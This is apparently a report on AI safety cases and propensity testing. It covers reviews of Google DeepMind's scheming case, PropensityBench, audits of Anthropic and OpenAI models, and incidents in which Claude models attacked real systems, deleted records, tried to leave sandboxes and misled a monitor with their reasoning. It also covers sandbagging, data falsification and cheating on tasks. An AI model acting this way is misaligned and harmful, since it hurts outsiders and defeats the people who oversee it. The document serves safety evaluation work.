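Most of the situational awareness tests were also alike. In nine of the eleven, the model had to notice that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file. A model that understood its situation fairly well could still fail because it was bad at using tools or gave up too soon. Most of the tests also took place in a single session, so they would miss awareness that builds up over time. The reviewers concluded that the results moderately supported the claim that the model could not reliably do these particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked basic situational awareness in real use. They reached a similar conclusion about stealth.

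Sandbagging could undermine both sets of tests by making the model appear to lack both stealth and awareness. The reviewers complained that Google DeepMind had not proved that the model wasn't sandbagging. Proof may be too much to ask, but the company could have made sandbagging less likely by fine-tuning the model on the tasks, a standard part of the inability argument that Clymer and colleagues describe. The reviewers found no such measures.

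They also doubted that any set of behavioural tests could be enough. Engineers of systems that can cause severe harm typically aim for failure probabilities of around one in a billion. A developer would need about three billion realistic trials without a failure to demonstrate that with 95% confidence by testing alone. No safety case that relies only on behavioural tests would meet that standard. Whether the standard is reasonable here depends on how much damage the model could do, which is hard to judge without a definition of severe harm or a clear description of the setting.

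#### Whether the case informed the release

The reviewers could not establish whether Google DeepMind had used the case to decide on the release. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the case, but the company's safety framework describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers held the case to the standard of a deployment decision. If Google DeepMind meant it only as research, the company had much less reason to include things like a full list of hazards or a description of how staff would supervise the model. But then the public does not know what argument, if any, convinced the company that the model was safe to use internally.

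Google DeepMind clarified its top claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft. The company had already raised ten of the 20 doubts on the reviewers' list, including that a model may act too fast for human oversight and that commercial pressure could weaken that oversight. It still expected its conclusion to hold in the near future. The reviewers fairly objected that it had disclosed these risks without estimating them or explaining why they were acceptable.

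Google DeepMind had claimed only that the case would cover immediate successors within four months, so the case had expired by the time the review appeared in April 2026. The review is therefore more useful as a guide to writing the next case than as a judgement on the models of that time.

#### Tests and engineering

The reviewers wanted evidence about the company as well as the model, such as how the company controls updates and whether anyone has the authority to stop a deployment. If the company does not control updates, test results for one version may not apply to the version that staff are using.

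Feakins and colleagues have a similar complaint about AI safety cases in general. Engineers consider an aircraft safe because of the decisions they made throughout its development, not only because it didn't crash during testing. Feakins and colleagues think frontier AI developers too often argue that a model is safe because they could not find a problem just before deployment. They want developers to start the safety case before training and maintain it until the system is retired. For a model that might help with weapons, the case could then include decisions about what to leave out of the training data. They also warn of "paper safety", in which a company writes the case mainly to approve a decision it has already made.

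The comparison with aircraft is limited because engineers know what each part of an engine is for, whereas developers often discover what a model can do after training it. Records of careful development therefore provide less assurance about a model than about an engine. Such records would still have helped in the Gemini case, where a reader has to guess how much the model changed between March and June.

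### When a customer needs the argument

Most companies that use a frontier model did not build it, so they may want to rely on the developer's safety case. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a 12-week role-play that tried this at RobotCorp, a fictional robotics company. Team members played the company's safety experts and its decision-maker.

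RobotCorp is an imaginary company that makes robots that work alongside people in places such as car factories. Its chief executive wanted programmers to use a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5, but the agent might introduce dangerous flaws into the robots' software. The team hoped to use Google DeepMind's scheming case as part of RobotCorp's safety case.

This didn't work, mainly because Google DeepMind's claim was about use inside Google and assumed Google's oversight. A customer gets the model without the people and systems that supervise it at Google. Barrett and colleagues concluded that the supposed inability argument was really an argument from safeguards. That seems right for the stealth half, since how much stealth a model needs depends on who is watching it.

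The harm threshold was also far too high for RobotCorp. The reviewers had set the threshold for severe harm at $1 billion, while RobotCorp wanted to keep losses from faulty code below $10 million. A flaw that cost $50 million, or made a robot kill one worker, would be a disaster for RobotCorp but would not contradict Google DeepMind's claim. The earlier review's unresolved doubts were another obstacle.

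The team then narrowed its plan to a coding agent for product developers and based its own safety argument on safeguards. RobotCorp would monitor the agent's code, design its robots to cope with harmful code that got through, and shut down affected systems when necessary. The claim would be valid for three months, and if the model changed, RobotCorp would have to recheck the agent before it could add code to the product.

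The team had no evidence yet that these safeguards would work, and some of the harmful code might reach robots that customers were using before anyone detected it. The team therefore changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to invest in developing the safeguards and gathering evidence. This would be a sensible result for a real company, since it would have found the gaps before putting anyone at risk.

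A role-play cannot show how often real customers face this problem or how badly it affects them. Google DeepMind had also not written its case for customers. Barrett and Bloomfield had both worked on the earlier review, so the trial does not independently confirm that review's criticisms. But the mismatch in oversight would be a problem for any customer that tried to reuse a case written for a developer's own offices.

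Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers publish component safety cases, which customers could build into their own. Suppliers of safety-critical parts for cars and railways already do something similar, stating the conditions under which a part is safe and what the buyer has to do. A frontier model's developer would state how it assumes customers will use and supervise the model, and describe the model's known failures. It would also publish capability results for an exact version and set of tools, so that customers can tell when an update makes those results out of date.

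An inability argument that assumed no oversight would be even more useful, because it would hold for every customer. Barrett and colleagues doubt that developers can still make one for the most capable models, partly because of the stealth and situational awareness that OpenAI's models showed in the Hugging Face incident. An argument that the model can be trusted in any setting would serve customers equally well, but the researchers know of no developer that has made one. Customers therefore have to design and test their own safeguards, often knowing much less about the model than its developer does.

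## Testing what a model tends to do

A developer that wants to argue that its model can be trusted needs evidence about what the model does when it has a choice. Propensity tests provide some of this evidence by putting the model in situations where it could break a rule, deceive someone or do damage, and counting how often it does. *PropensityBench* calls for making such tests a prerequisite for deploying frontier models.

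### The argument over propensity tests

Propensity tests measure whether a model that can break into computer systems would do so while, for example, fixing a customer's website. More capability testing won't show this. *PropensityBench* argues for running propensity tests on weaker models too, because a model may hide an ability or gain it quickly through fine-tuning or new tools. A developer that had measured only ability would then learn too late how the model tends to use it.

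A sceptic could reply that users can change a model's default behaviour with a jailbreak, or by downloading the weights and retraining it. An experiment by Anthropic shows how much training matters. In a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face, none of the eight Claude models tested in their normal form carried out the attack. A variant of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its tasks did so in 38% of runs.

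Tests of a model's tendencies are of limited use for assessing misuse, because an attacker can override those tendencies. A developer worried about bioterrorists learns more from attacking its own safeguards than from watching how the model treats ordinary users. The tests are much more useful for harm that nobody asked for. A coding agent might delete a customer's records because that is the quickest way to finish a job, without an attacker overriding its tendencies.

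A developer could also game the tests by training the model on similar scenarios until its score improved, without changing its behaviour much elsewhere. Keeping the scenarios private or writing them after training ends can reduce this problem. A model that recognises a test and behaves differently because of it is harder to deal with. Even without these problems, a clean result may be falsely reassuring, since the model will encounter far more situations in use than any tester can set up.

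### A forbidden tool that works

In each *PropensityBench* task, an AI agent has two simulated tools, one safe and one harmful. The instructions warn it not to use the harmful tool and explain the damage that would follow. The safe tool then fails every time, with an error message that reports a fault in the tool's own software. The agent can keep trying, give up, or use the forbidden tool. Either tool would finish the task if it worked, so the choice depends far more on the agent's inclination than on its skill.

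The researchers wrote 979 scenarios about cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, and self-proliferation. They ran each one under six kinds of pressure, for a total of 5,874 tasks. For example, the agent might be short of time, money or other resources, or face a threat to its survival. They increased the pressure in steps to see when the agent gave in.

OpenAI's o3 had the lowest propensity to use the harmful tools, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, with a score of 79.0% under pressure. The researchers examined four models most closely, including these two, and all four chose harmful tools much more often under high pressure than under none.

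The names of the tools mattered too. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 15.8% when the harmful tool had an alarming name and 59.3% when it had an innocuous one, although the tool's function and the warnings about it were identical. This is probably the benchmark's most useful result for a developer. It suggests that the model had partly learned to avoid words that sound dangerous, which would offer little protection in a workplace where dangerous tools have ordinary names.

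These percentages don't predict how often a model would cause harm in ordinary use, because safe tools rarely fail every time and few agents have access to a tool for spreading pathogens. The models tested are also at least a year old. The comparisons between conditions are more informative than the rates, because they show what kinds of situation a developer should test.

### Asking the model

*PropensityBench* also found a large gap between what models could say about safety policies and what they did. Tests that describe a situation in a few sentences and ask the model what it would do, or which action is right, are easier to run but measure only what the model can say.

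*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* argues that a language model's answers to questionnaires are poor evidence of how it will behave as an agent. The paper compares these questionnaires to personality tests. A test of extraversion is useful only if people who score highly also behave like extraverts. Likewise, a model's answers are useful only if they predict what it will do as an agent with tools, in situations that may differ from those in the questionnaire.

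In the paper's example, a model reads in a questionnaire that a new version will replace it tomorrow, and has to answer whether it would secretly copy itself to avoid this. An agent at work in a company would have to infer the same facts from a cheerful email about an upgrade, on a screen that also shows lunch plans and a fire safety policy. Nobody would point out the opportunity or list the options. The agent would also act in many small steps and see the result of each one, while the model with the questionnaire writes a single reply.

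The paper describes its evidence as preliminary and leaves open whether answers carry over to behavior. Questionnaires are still a quick way to find models that give alarming answers, but a reassuring answer deserves much less weight, particularly for a model that will have access to a company's files.

### Audits and monitoring at Anthropic

Anthropic's broadest propensity test is an automated behavioural audit. An AI auditor plays the people and computer systems the model deals with, and steers events towards situations where the model might misbehave. AI graders then score the transcripts. The audit of Claude Mythos Preview consisted of 2,300 sessions across about 1,150 scenarios, according to *Section 4a*, an online summary of part of that model's system card. The auditor could also give the model real computer tools in a sealed environment.

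Mythos Preview improved on earlier models on nearly every measure. Most of the harmful behaviour the auditor drew out involved sexual content, fake grassroots political campaigns and questions about making illegal drugs. Later in 2026, Anthropic described Claude Opus 5 as its most aligned model so far on this audit, ahead of Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 on a variety of measures.

A developer can use such rankings to check whether its training is improving. It can't use them to predict how often the released model will misbehave, because the auditor tries to elicit misbehavior and nobody knows how often real users create similar conditions.

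Anthropic therefore combines the audit with reports from staff who try a model early, automated monitoring of internal use, a review of the training data, and Claude's review of the whole assessment. Claude's review is a weak check because Claude may have the same blind spots as the model under review.

The advantage of monitoring is that it covers a model's real work. Anthropic used it to discover that Mythos 5.1 was launching helper agents with permission checks disabled. In August 2026, the company extended its monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The disadvantage is that monitoring detects problems only once staff are using the model, so it can inform the decision to release the model publicly but not the earlier decision to let staff use it.

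### OpenAI's tests for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI tested whether Astra would respect restrictions and compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol. The table gives the share of runs in which each model misbehaved. Both models ran at their highest reasoning setting for the first three rows.

| Situation | What counted as misbehaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second model blocks a command as unsafe | Retrying the command or getting around the block | 5% | 0% |
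| The model meets a barrier such as an access error | Looking for a way around it | 64% | 19% |
| A very hard hacking task has an easier target planted outside it | Attacking the planted target | 55.4% | 0% |
| A message board contains improper instructions | Following them | 52% | 0% |
| Office work with ambiguous instructions | Causing an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised payment | 18.8% | 3.4% |
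| The same work, with rules on when to ask for approval | Causing an unintended outcome | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Past coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff | An action to which a reasonable user would strongly object | 0.135% | 0.063% |

These are large improvements, and OpenAI could not have trained Astra on the first two tests because it designed them after training had finished. In the third, Astra solved the assigned task in only 1.3% of runs, but it left the planted target alone in every run where it failed. The 19% in the second row mostly concerns low-stakes situations, but it shows that Astra does not always stop at a barrier.

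The last row comes from what OpenAI calls a deployment simulation. The company took 54,218 real tasks, kept each conversation up to a certain point, and had each model continue from there with simulated tools. Astra's continuations produced 34 serious flags and Sol's produced 73. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it read the company's chat messages with a credential that nobody had clearly authorised it to use. This method shows how often such behaviour occurs much better than a test designed to tempt the model, at least for coding work inside OpenAI.

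Tests by an outside group, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), were less reassuring. AISI gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked software projects outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not say whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. AISI said in a 28 September post that Astra did this more often than earlier OpenAI models.

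That seems to contradict OpenAI's comparison, in which Astra did better than Sol in every row. The tests may measure different things. Astra seems good at respecting restrictions that it has been told about or has just encountered, and less reliable when it has to infer them. AISI also noted that Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated, so the attacks may overstate what it would do to real targets. A developer that had run only one of these sets of tests would still have been misled.

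### Cheating on ordinary tasks

Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. It runs each model through 25 private scenarios and averages the cheating rates. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, compared with 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for its Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Hydrogen cheated more than twice as often as Neon, so a customer can't assume that a developer's models all behave alike.

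The average cheating rate doesn't show whether a model cheats constantly in one scenario or occasionally in all of them. In the first case, the developer could look for the situation that triggers the cheating, but in the second, users would have to check all the model's work.

Low cheating rates may also depend on the tasks being easy enough to do honestly. *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML, reports that models that almost never cheated on standard tests cheated more on harder versions. Cheating also depends partly on the environment. Simple changes that closed off opportunities to cheat cut the rate by 5.7 percentage points, or 88%, without reducing the models' success. That implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%.

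Cheating on a coding task, though far from catastrophic, matters to a release decision mainly because it may lead to other misconduct. Anthropic suspects that models which learn to exploit flawed training tasks become more willing to cross other boundaries, and the 38% result for its deliberately trained variant supports this.

### What a clean record can rule out

Suppose a model misbehaves in a proportion *p* of runs, and that the runs are independent. The chance that it behaves well in all of *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find an upper limit with 95% confidence, a tester looks for the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

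(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a model commits no bad act in 3,000 test runs, its true rate of bad acts could still be as high as about 0.1%. At that rate, it would commit 10,000 bad acts over ten million runs, which a popular agent might complete quickly. The test result is also consistent with a true rate of zero. To bring the upper limit down to one bad act in ten million runs, the tester would need 30 million runs without a bad act.

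A small test can easily miss a rare behaviour. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, ran a simulated research task in which GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs and Astra did so in 17 of 10,000, or 0.17%. If Apollo had given Astra only 100 runs, it would have had about an 84% chance of seeing no falsification. When the prompt explained the harm that false data would cause, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs. By the formula, the true rate could still be as high as 0.015%, or 1,500 cases in ten million.

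The formula is optimistic because repeated runs of the same scenario are not really independent. If the 3,000 runs consist of 30 scenarios run 100 times each, and whether the model misbehaves depends almost entirely on the scenario, the tester has closer to 30 observations than 3,000. As many as one in ten similar scenarios could then trigger the behaviour. New scenarios usually add more information than further repeats, so it makes sense that the audit of Mythos Preview averaged only two sessions per scenario.

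Testers can partly overcome this by concentrating on situations where misbehaviour is most likely. Suppose such a situation arises once in 100,000 runs, and the model misbehaves 80% of the time when it does. A random sample of 3,000 runs would miss the problem about 98% of the time, but a tester who recreated the situation would probably find it on the first or second attempt. Including a model known to misbehave also helps. Because Anthropic's deliberately trained variant attacked the simulated Hugging Face, the zeros for the other models are stronger evidence than they would be if no model had failed the test.

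The tester still has to think of the right situation, and neither method helps if the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

### When the model recognises the test

A model that recognises it is being tested (evaluation awareness) might behave better than it would in real use. The simplest check is to search the model's written reasoning for remarks about tests. In OpenAI's deployment simulation, such remarks appeared in 9.6% of Astra's runs, 2.8% of Sol's and 0.76% of the original conversations. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had made them, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so openly stated awareness does not explain its advantage.

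But a model can recognise a test without writing that down, and Astra writes down less of its reasoning than Sol did. OpenAI therefore also checks how realistic the simulation is. It shows a second model, the judge, the real and simulated versions of the same work and asks which is real. The judge picked the simulated version of Astra's work as real 42.6% of the time. A perfect simulation would be picked 50% of the time, so this one is fairly convincing, at least to that judge.

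Developers can also examine a model's internal activity. In Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic identified activity associated with recognising a test, suppressed it, and repeated the behavioural audit. Some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly, especially cooperation with misuse. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with Anthropic that awareness of being tested was not yet distorting the results much, but stressed that this could change. Anthropic found that internal activity in the later Claude Sonnet 5 largely distinguished tests from real use, though the effect on the model's behaviour still seemed modest.

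Other testers are less willing to discount the problem. In Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning mentioned being in an evaluation in 41.1% of runs at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo, which had only three days for its work, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence that Astra was either aligned or misaligned. AISI tested whether Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 would sabotage AI safety research. Neither model started any sabotage, though Mythos Preview was about twice as likely as Opus 4.6 to continue sabotage already under way. AISI said it could not rule out that the models had behaved well because they recognised the test.

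One response is to make tests harder to recognise. AISI built a tool for this based on Petri, a public version of Anthropic's auditing software. The tool simulates a coding agent at work inside an AI company. Making tests convincing may get harder as models improve, because the tester has to invent a whole workplace and a single mistake can be enough for the model to recognise the test.

A model that believes it is being tested can also look worse than it is, because it may be careless in ways it would avoid if it thought the situation was real. In 2026, several Claude models concluded that they were in an exercise when they were actually attacking real systems.

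### The cyber-test incidents

All four incidents that Anthropic investigated happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. Each model was told to retrieve a piece of secret information from a fictional target and that it had no internet access, but the partner's environment was connected to the internet by mistake. As usual in such tests, the safeguards against cyberattacks were off. The models worked for 10 to 34 hours in each run.

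| Model | What it did | How its reasoning described the target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and got into a security company's database | As part of a simulation |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's, copied user data and deleted records | As a real company that was part of the exercise |
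| An internal research model | Got into an unrelated outside system, then stopped | As part of a replica of the internet, until it realised otherwise |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after trying to abandon the task | As machines set up for the exercise |

Anthropic later acknowledged that its auditing before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. The system card for Mythos 5 had described the model's behaviour as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's, slightly worse than Mythos Preview's and better than that of every other earlier Claude model. Anthropic had seen this type of behaviour, but not how far the model would go. The card said that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that it seemed aware that it was crossing a line when it did.

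The audit had a gap because Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that the model could not solve within the rules and that gave mixed signals about whether it was real. Even a random sample of its cybersecurity tests would probably have missed the problem. The first search found six such runs among roughly 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic thought a model might have reached the internet. A random sample of 2,300 of those transcripts would have had about a 91% chance of missing all six.

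#### What the models believed

In its first account of the incidents, on 30 July, Anthropic treated them as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models had repeatedly written in their reasoning that the targets were part of the exercise. By September it had changed its mind, and said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they had written.

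Several experiments led to this change. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 single pieces of evidence from the incident, without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely than the original model to conclude that the system was real. The original seems to have interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. Anthropic also replayed parts of the incident with stronger hints that the surroundings were real. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly went ahead anyway, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

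The other models behaved somewhat better. Opus 4.7 was much less likely to continue the attack once Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised it. The internal research model stopped as soon as it concluded that its target was real. This may have been luck, because it usually continued when Anthropic replayed that moment.

Mythos 5's reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews transcripts after the event. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions in the incident because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. Anthropic says newer monitors, which can stop a run in progress, catch this behaviour reliably. Those monitors were built with the incidents in mind, though, so the next unexpected behaviour will test them better.

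#### Repeating the scenario

Anthropic then built a simulated exercise that could not be solved without breaking the rules and ran each model through it 150 times. It counted the runs in which the model took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into an outsider's system or deceiving a person. In a separate set of tasks outside cybersecurity, it measured how often the models tried to get out of their sealed environment.

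| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sealed environment |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about twice as often as Opus 4.8, the model its system card had compared it to. The newest models did clearly better than Mythos 5, but on the hacking exercise they did no better than Opus 4.6 and 4.7, so the improvement there may mainly reflect that Mythos 5 was unusually bad. The second column shows steadier progress.

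These rates are hard to apply to real use, because the auditor was trying to provoke harmful behaviour and Anthropic doesn't know how often agents face impossible tasks with unclear limits. Whenever a model took a severely harmful action, its reasoning had correctly described some part of the situation as fake. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 might have stopped if the targets had been real, but it would be unwise to count on that, because Mythos 5 had previously misjudged whether a situation was real.

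### AISI replays its own incident

AISI had a separate incident in July 2026, while testing models with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI had run one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions AISI catalogued, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks*. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI found that no harm resulted.

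AISI later replayed the scenario to find out why, and published the results in October. Telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real person with no connection to the exercise did not lower the rate of attacks. Yet when AISI asked separately about attacking the target, the model often answered that doing so would be harmful, so a questionnaire would not have revealed the attacks.

The replay also weakens the most charitable explanation of Mythos 5's behaviour, that it attacked only because it was confused about what was real. If confusion were the only cause, telling the model plainly that the target was a real person should have made some difference. But the model may not have believed the statement, since a replay is a simulation and some testers lie to models.

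Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay. They also said more often that they were being tested, so AISI could not tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real targets. Testers would like to see misbehaviour fall without test awareness rising, but so far the two have tended to move in opposite directions.

### What decision a propensity test could support

A propensity test supports a decision to hold a model back much better than a decision to release it. If a model attacks outsiders in a realistic test, the developer has found something it needs to explain or fix, whereas good behaviour shows only that such attacks are uncommon in situations like those tested.

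A developer could therefore commit in advance to withhold a model from staff and customers if it takes a severe unauthorised action in more than a set number of runs. The developer would need to specify how testers choose the scenarios, which model version and tools they use, how many runs they do, and what counts as severe. It should also state how to treat runs in which the model seems to recognise the test. Excluding such a run makes sense if the model behaved well because it thought it was being tested. If the model attacked someone because it thought the target was fake, the run should probably count, given what happened with Mythos 5.

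A rule for release would have to combine the test with other protections. Suppose a developer will accept ten severe acts in ten million runs. To show by testing alone that the rate is that low, it would need three million runs without a severe act. If monitoring stopped 99% of severe acts before they did harm, 30,000 such runs would be enough, which is expensive but possible. The calculation assumes that the monitor works equally well on the acts that matter most. That assumption could fail if a model misleads the monitor with its reasoning, as Mythos 5 can.

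Comparing a model with its predecessor is easier than setting an absolute limit, but the comparison can mislead, as Anthropic found with Mythos 5. Anthropic trained one version of the model with some tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure when it ran into a legitimate obstacle. It left these tasks out of a second version, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy. The second version did slightly worse on the alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found this version much more useful. Anthropic released it as Mythos 5 and now thinks removing the tasks was a mistake. A rule against any clear decline would not have prevented the release, because the tests did not include the situation in which the decline was obvious.

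In other cases a developer has found that a model behaves worse than its predecessor and released it anyway. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended in coding tasks. It released GPT-5.6 with safeguards designed for each model's capabilities. That may have been reasonable for a fairly mild problem, but the public could not have known beforehand how bad the result would have to be to change the decision.

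None of the largest developers seems to have published such a limit for its agents. Google DeepMind's framework lets the company consider propensity but doesn't specify a result that would hold a model back. Anthropic has made its simulated hacking and escape scenarios a standard part of testing before release, and the incidents contributed to its higher rating for misalignment risk, but it has not said what rate would be too high. xAI's 2025 limit on dishonest answers is a number set in advance, but it covers what a model says, not what an agent does.

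OpenAI has come closest with Astra, which had to pass alignment tests before staff could use it, but the company has not published the pass mark. It also says it will not let its ability to monitor its models decline "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that they are aligned. It has not yet specified the limit.

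## Combining the evidence and having outsiders check it

A propensity test can show that a model rarely misbehaves in the situations tested. Before relying on that result, a developer also has to ask how much harm the model could do if it misbehaved, and whether anyone would stop it in time. Anthropic has come closest to writing out the whole argument for deployed models. It published a pilot report in October 2025, a report on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and a 186-page Risk Report in August 2026 with a long section on misalignment.

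### From weak models to watched ones

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concludes that there is a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 would act on its own in a way that substantially contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic wrote the report as practice for duties that its scaling policy might later impose.

Anthropic's case depended mainly on the models' limitations. Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work. It could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, even when told to. Anthropic also thought the model was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

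By February, in Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6, unreliability on complex tasks was no longer a main claim and only supported another one. Anthropic now argued that the model was too limited at secret reasoning and long-term planning to do ambitious harm while security and monitoring were in place. As the models improved, the argument came to depend more on people monitoring them.

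Both reports trace eight pathways to a catastrophe. A model might quietly do poor work on safety research, or sabotage a chosen project. It might plant flaws in code or training data for later models to exploit, copy itself out of the company, or run unauthorised copies inside it. It might also undermine another AI developer or a government. The pilot included a ninth, leaks that damage the developer, which Anthropic later dropped.

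METR reviewed both reports and agreed with both conclusions, but was less comfortable the second time. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) accepted Anthropic's assessment of all nine pathways and mostly accepted that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning. METR's main concern was that a model might not need to write down a simple misaligned thought. It thought this was unlikely to make Opus 4 dangerous, partly because the model was not very capable.

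For Opus 4.6, METR fully agreed with Anthropic about five of the eight pathways and mostly agreed about the other three. But METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) gives a verdict of "uncertain" on the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. METR thought the model could probably tell that many of the test scenarios were artificial, and it knew of some mild misbehaviour that the tests had missed. It also found little evidence that set an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. Anthropic had relied mainly on a small staff survey, and had not trained the model to hide its reasoning to see how well it could learn to do so.

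METR also admitted that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence for a reviewer in March, but nobody has it on the day a model is released.

### The August argument

The August report covers Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, the more capable model that Anthropic kept for its own staff. Anthropic defines misalignment as a property of a particular computation. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a computation is misaligned if it could influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. A misaligned computation does not have to leave a visible trace.

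Anthropic calls a form of misalignment "known" if it has reason to think that form exists, as with Mythos 5's habit of recklessly pursuing a task. Unknown misalignment may be pervasive, appearing across a wide range of inputs, or context-dependent, appearing only in conditions narrow enough for testing to miss. A hidden aim that shaped most of the model's work would be pervasive, while a tendency to sabotage only one kind of project would be context-dependent.

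The total risk is then a sum over the three kinds:

*R* = Σ *p* × *h* × *u*

where *p* is the chance that a kind of misalignment exists, *h* is the harm it would do if nobody intervened, and *u* is the share of that harm that nobody prevents. The table gives Anthropic's judgements in words.

| Kind of misalignment | Does it exist? | How much harm could it do? | Would someone prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
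| Known | Yes, Anthropic has seen examples | Little that is catastrophic | Likely |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely | Potentially catastrophic | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Harder to rule out | Low expected harm, allowing for how likely it is | Likely |

The formula is true by definition, so it is not evidence that the risk is low. But it lets critics dispute a particular entry instead of the whole conclusion. Mowshowitz did this, objecting most clearly to the entry for preventing harm from pervasive misalignment. If such misalignment existed and Anthropic didn't know about it, the company would already badly misunderstand its models, and its protections would probably be badly flawed too.

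Mowshowitz also doubted that context-dependent misalignment is much less worrying than the pervasive kind, because a model might misbehave only when it is confident that nobody is testing it. This objection is strong because the narrow conditions that testing misses are not a random sample, and they may include some in which misbehaviour would do the most damage.

To complete the argument, Anthropic also claims that its eight pathways cover the important dangers and that the risk from somebody deliberately building misalignment into a model is low. Mowshowitz rejected the claim about the pathways because a developer that prepares for eight listed dangers learns little about how it would handle a ninth. The threat model also concentrates on intentional harm, but much of the damage in the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI seemed to be a by-product of models pursuing something else. A developer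 could rule out every form of deliberate sabotage and still be exposed to this kind of damage.

### If the models can hide

Most of these judgements depend on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic means the ability to undermine the oversight it relies on, for instance by planning something harmful without leaving evidence that a monitor or tester would notice. A clean record in testing is good evidence against severe hidden misalignment if models lack this ability, but much weaker evidence if they have it. Monitoring would also be less likely to stop models that have this ability, and Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail in that case.

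The table below uses invented numbers to make the dependence easier to see. Each cell is the chance that the misalignment exists, multiplied by the chance that it would cause a catastrophe if nobody intervened and by the chance that nobody would intervene.

| Kind of misalignment | Models cannot hide well | Models can hide well |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 1 × 0.0001 × 0.1 = 10 in a million | 1 × 0.0001 × 0.8 = 80 in a million |
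| Unknown and pervasive | 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 50 in a million | 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 900 in a million |
| Unknown and context-dependent | 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 40 in a million | 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.8 = 800 in a million |
| Total | 100 in a million | 1,780 in a million |

Suppose Anthropic were 90% sure that its models cannot hide well. The overall risk would be 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 1,780, or 268 in a million. A 10% doubt about a single claim would nearly triple the estimate, and two thirds of the risk would come from the possibility that the claim is false. A reviewer with a week to spend on the August argument should probably spend most of it checking this claim.

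Anthropic's evidence comes largely from tests in which models were poor at reasoning without writing their thoughts down, at leaving things out of their written reasoning, at disguising their actions and at choosing when to misbehave. Mowshowitz thought the claim was probably true for now, but pointed out that a model good at hiding might hide that ability in a test.

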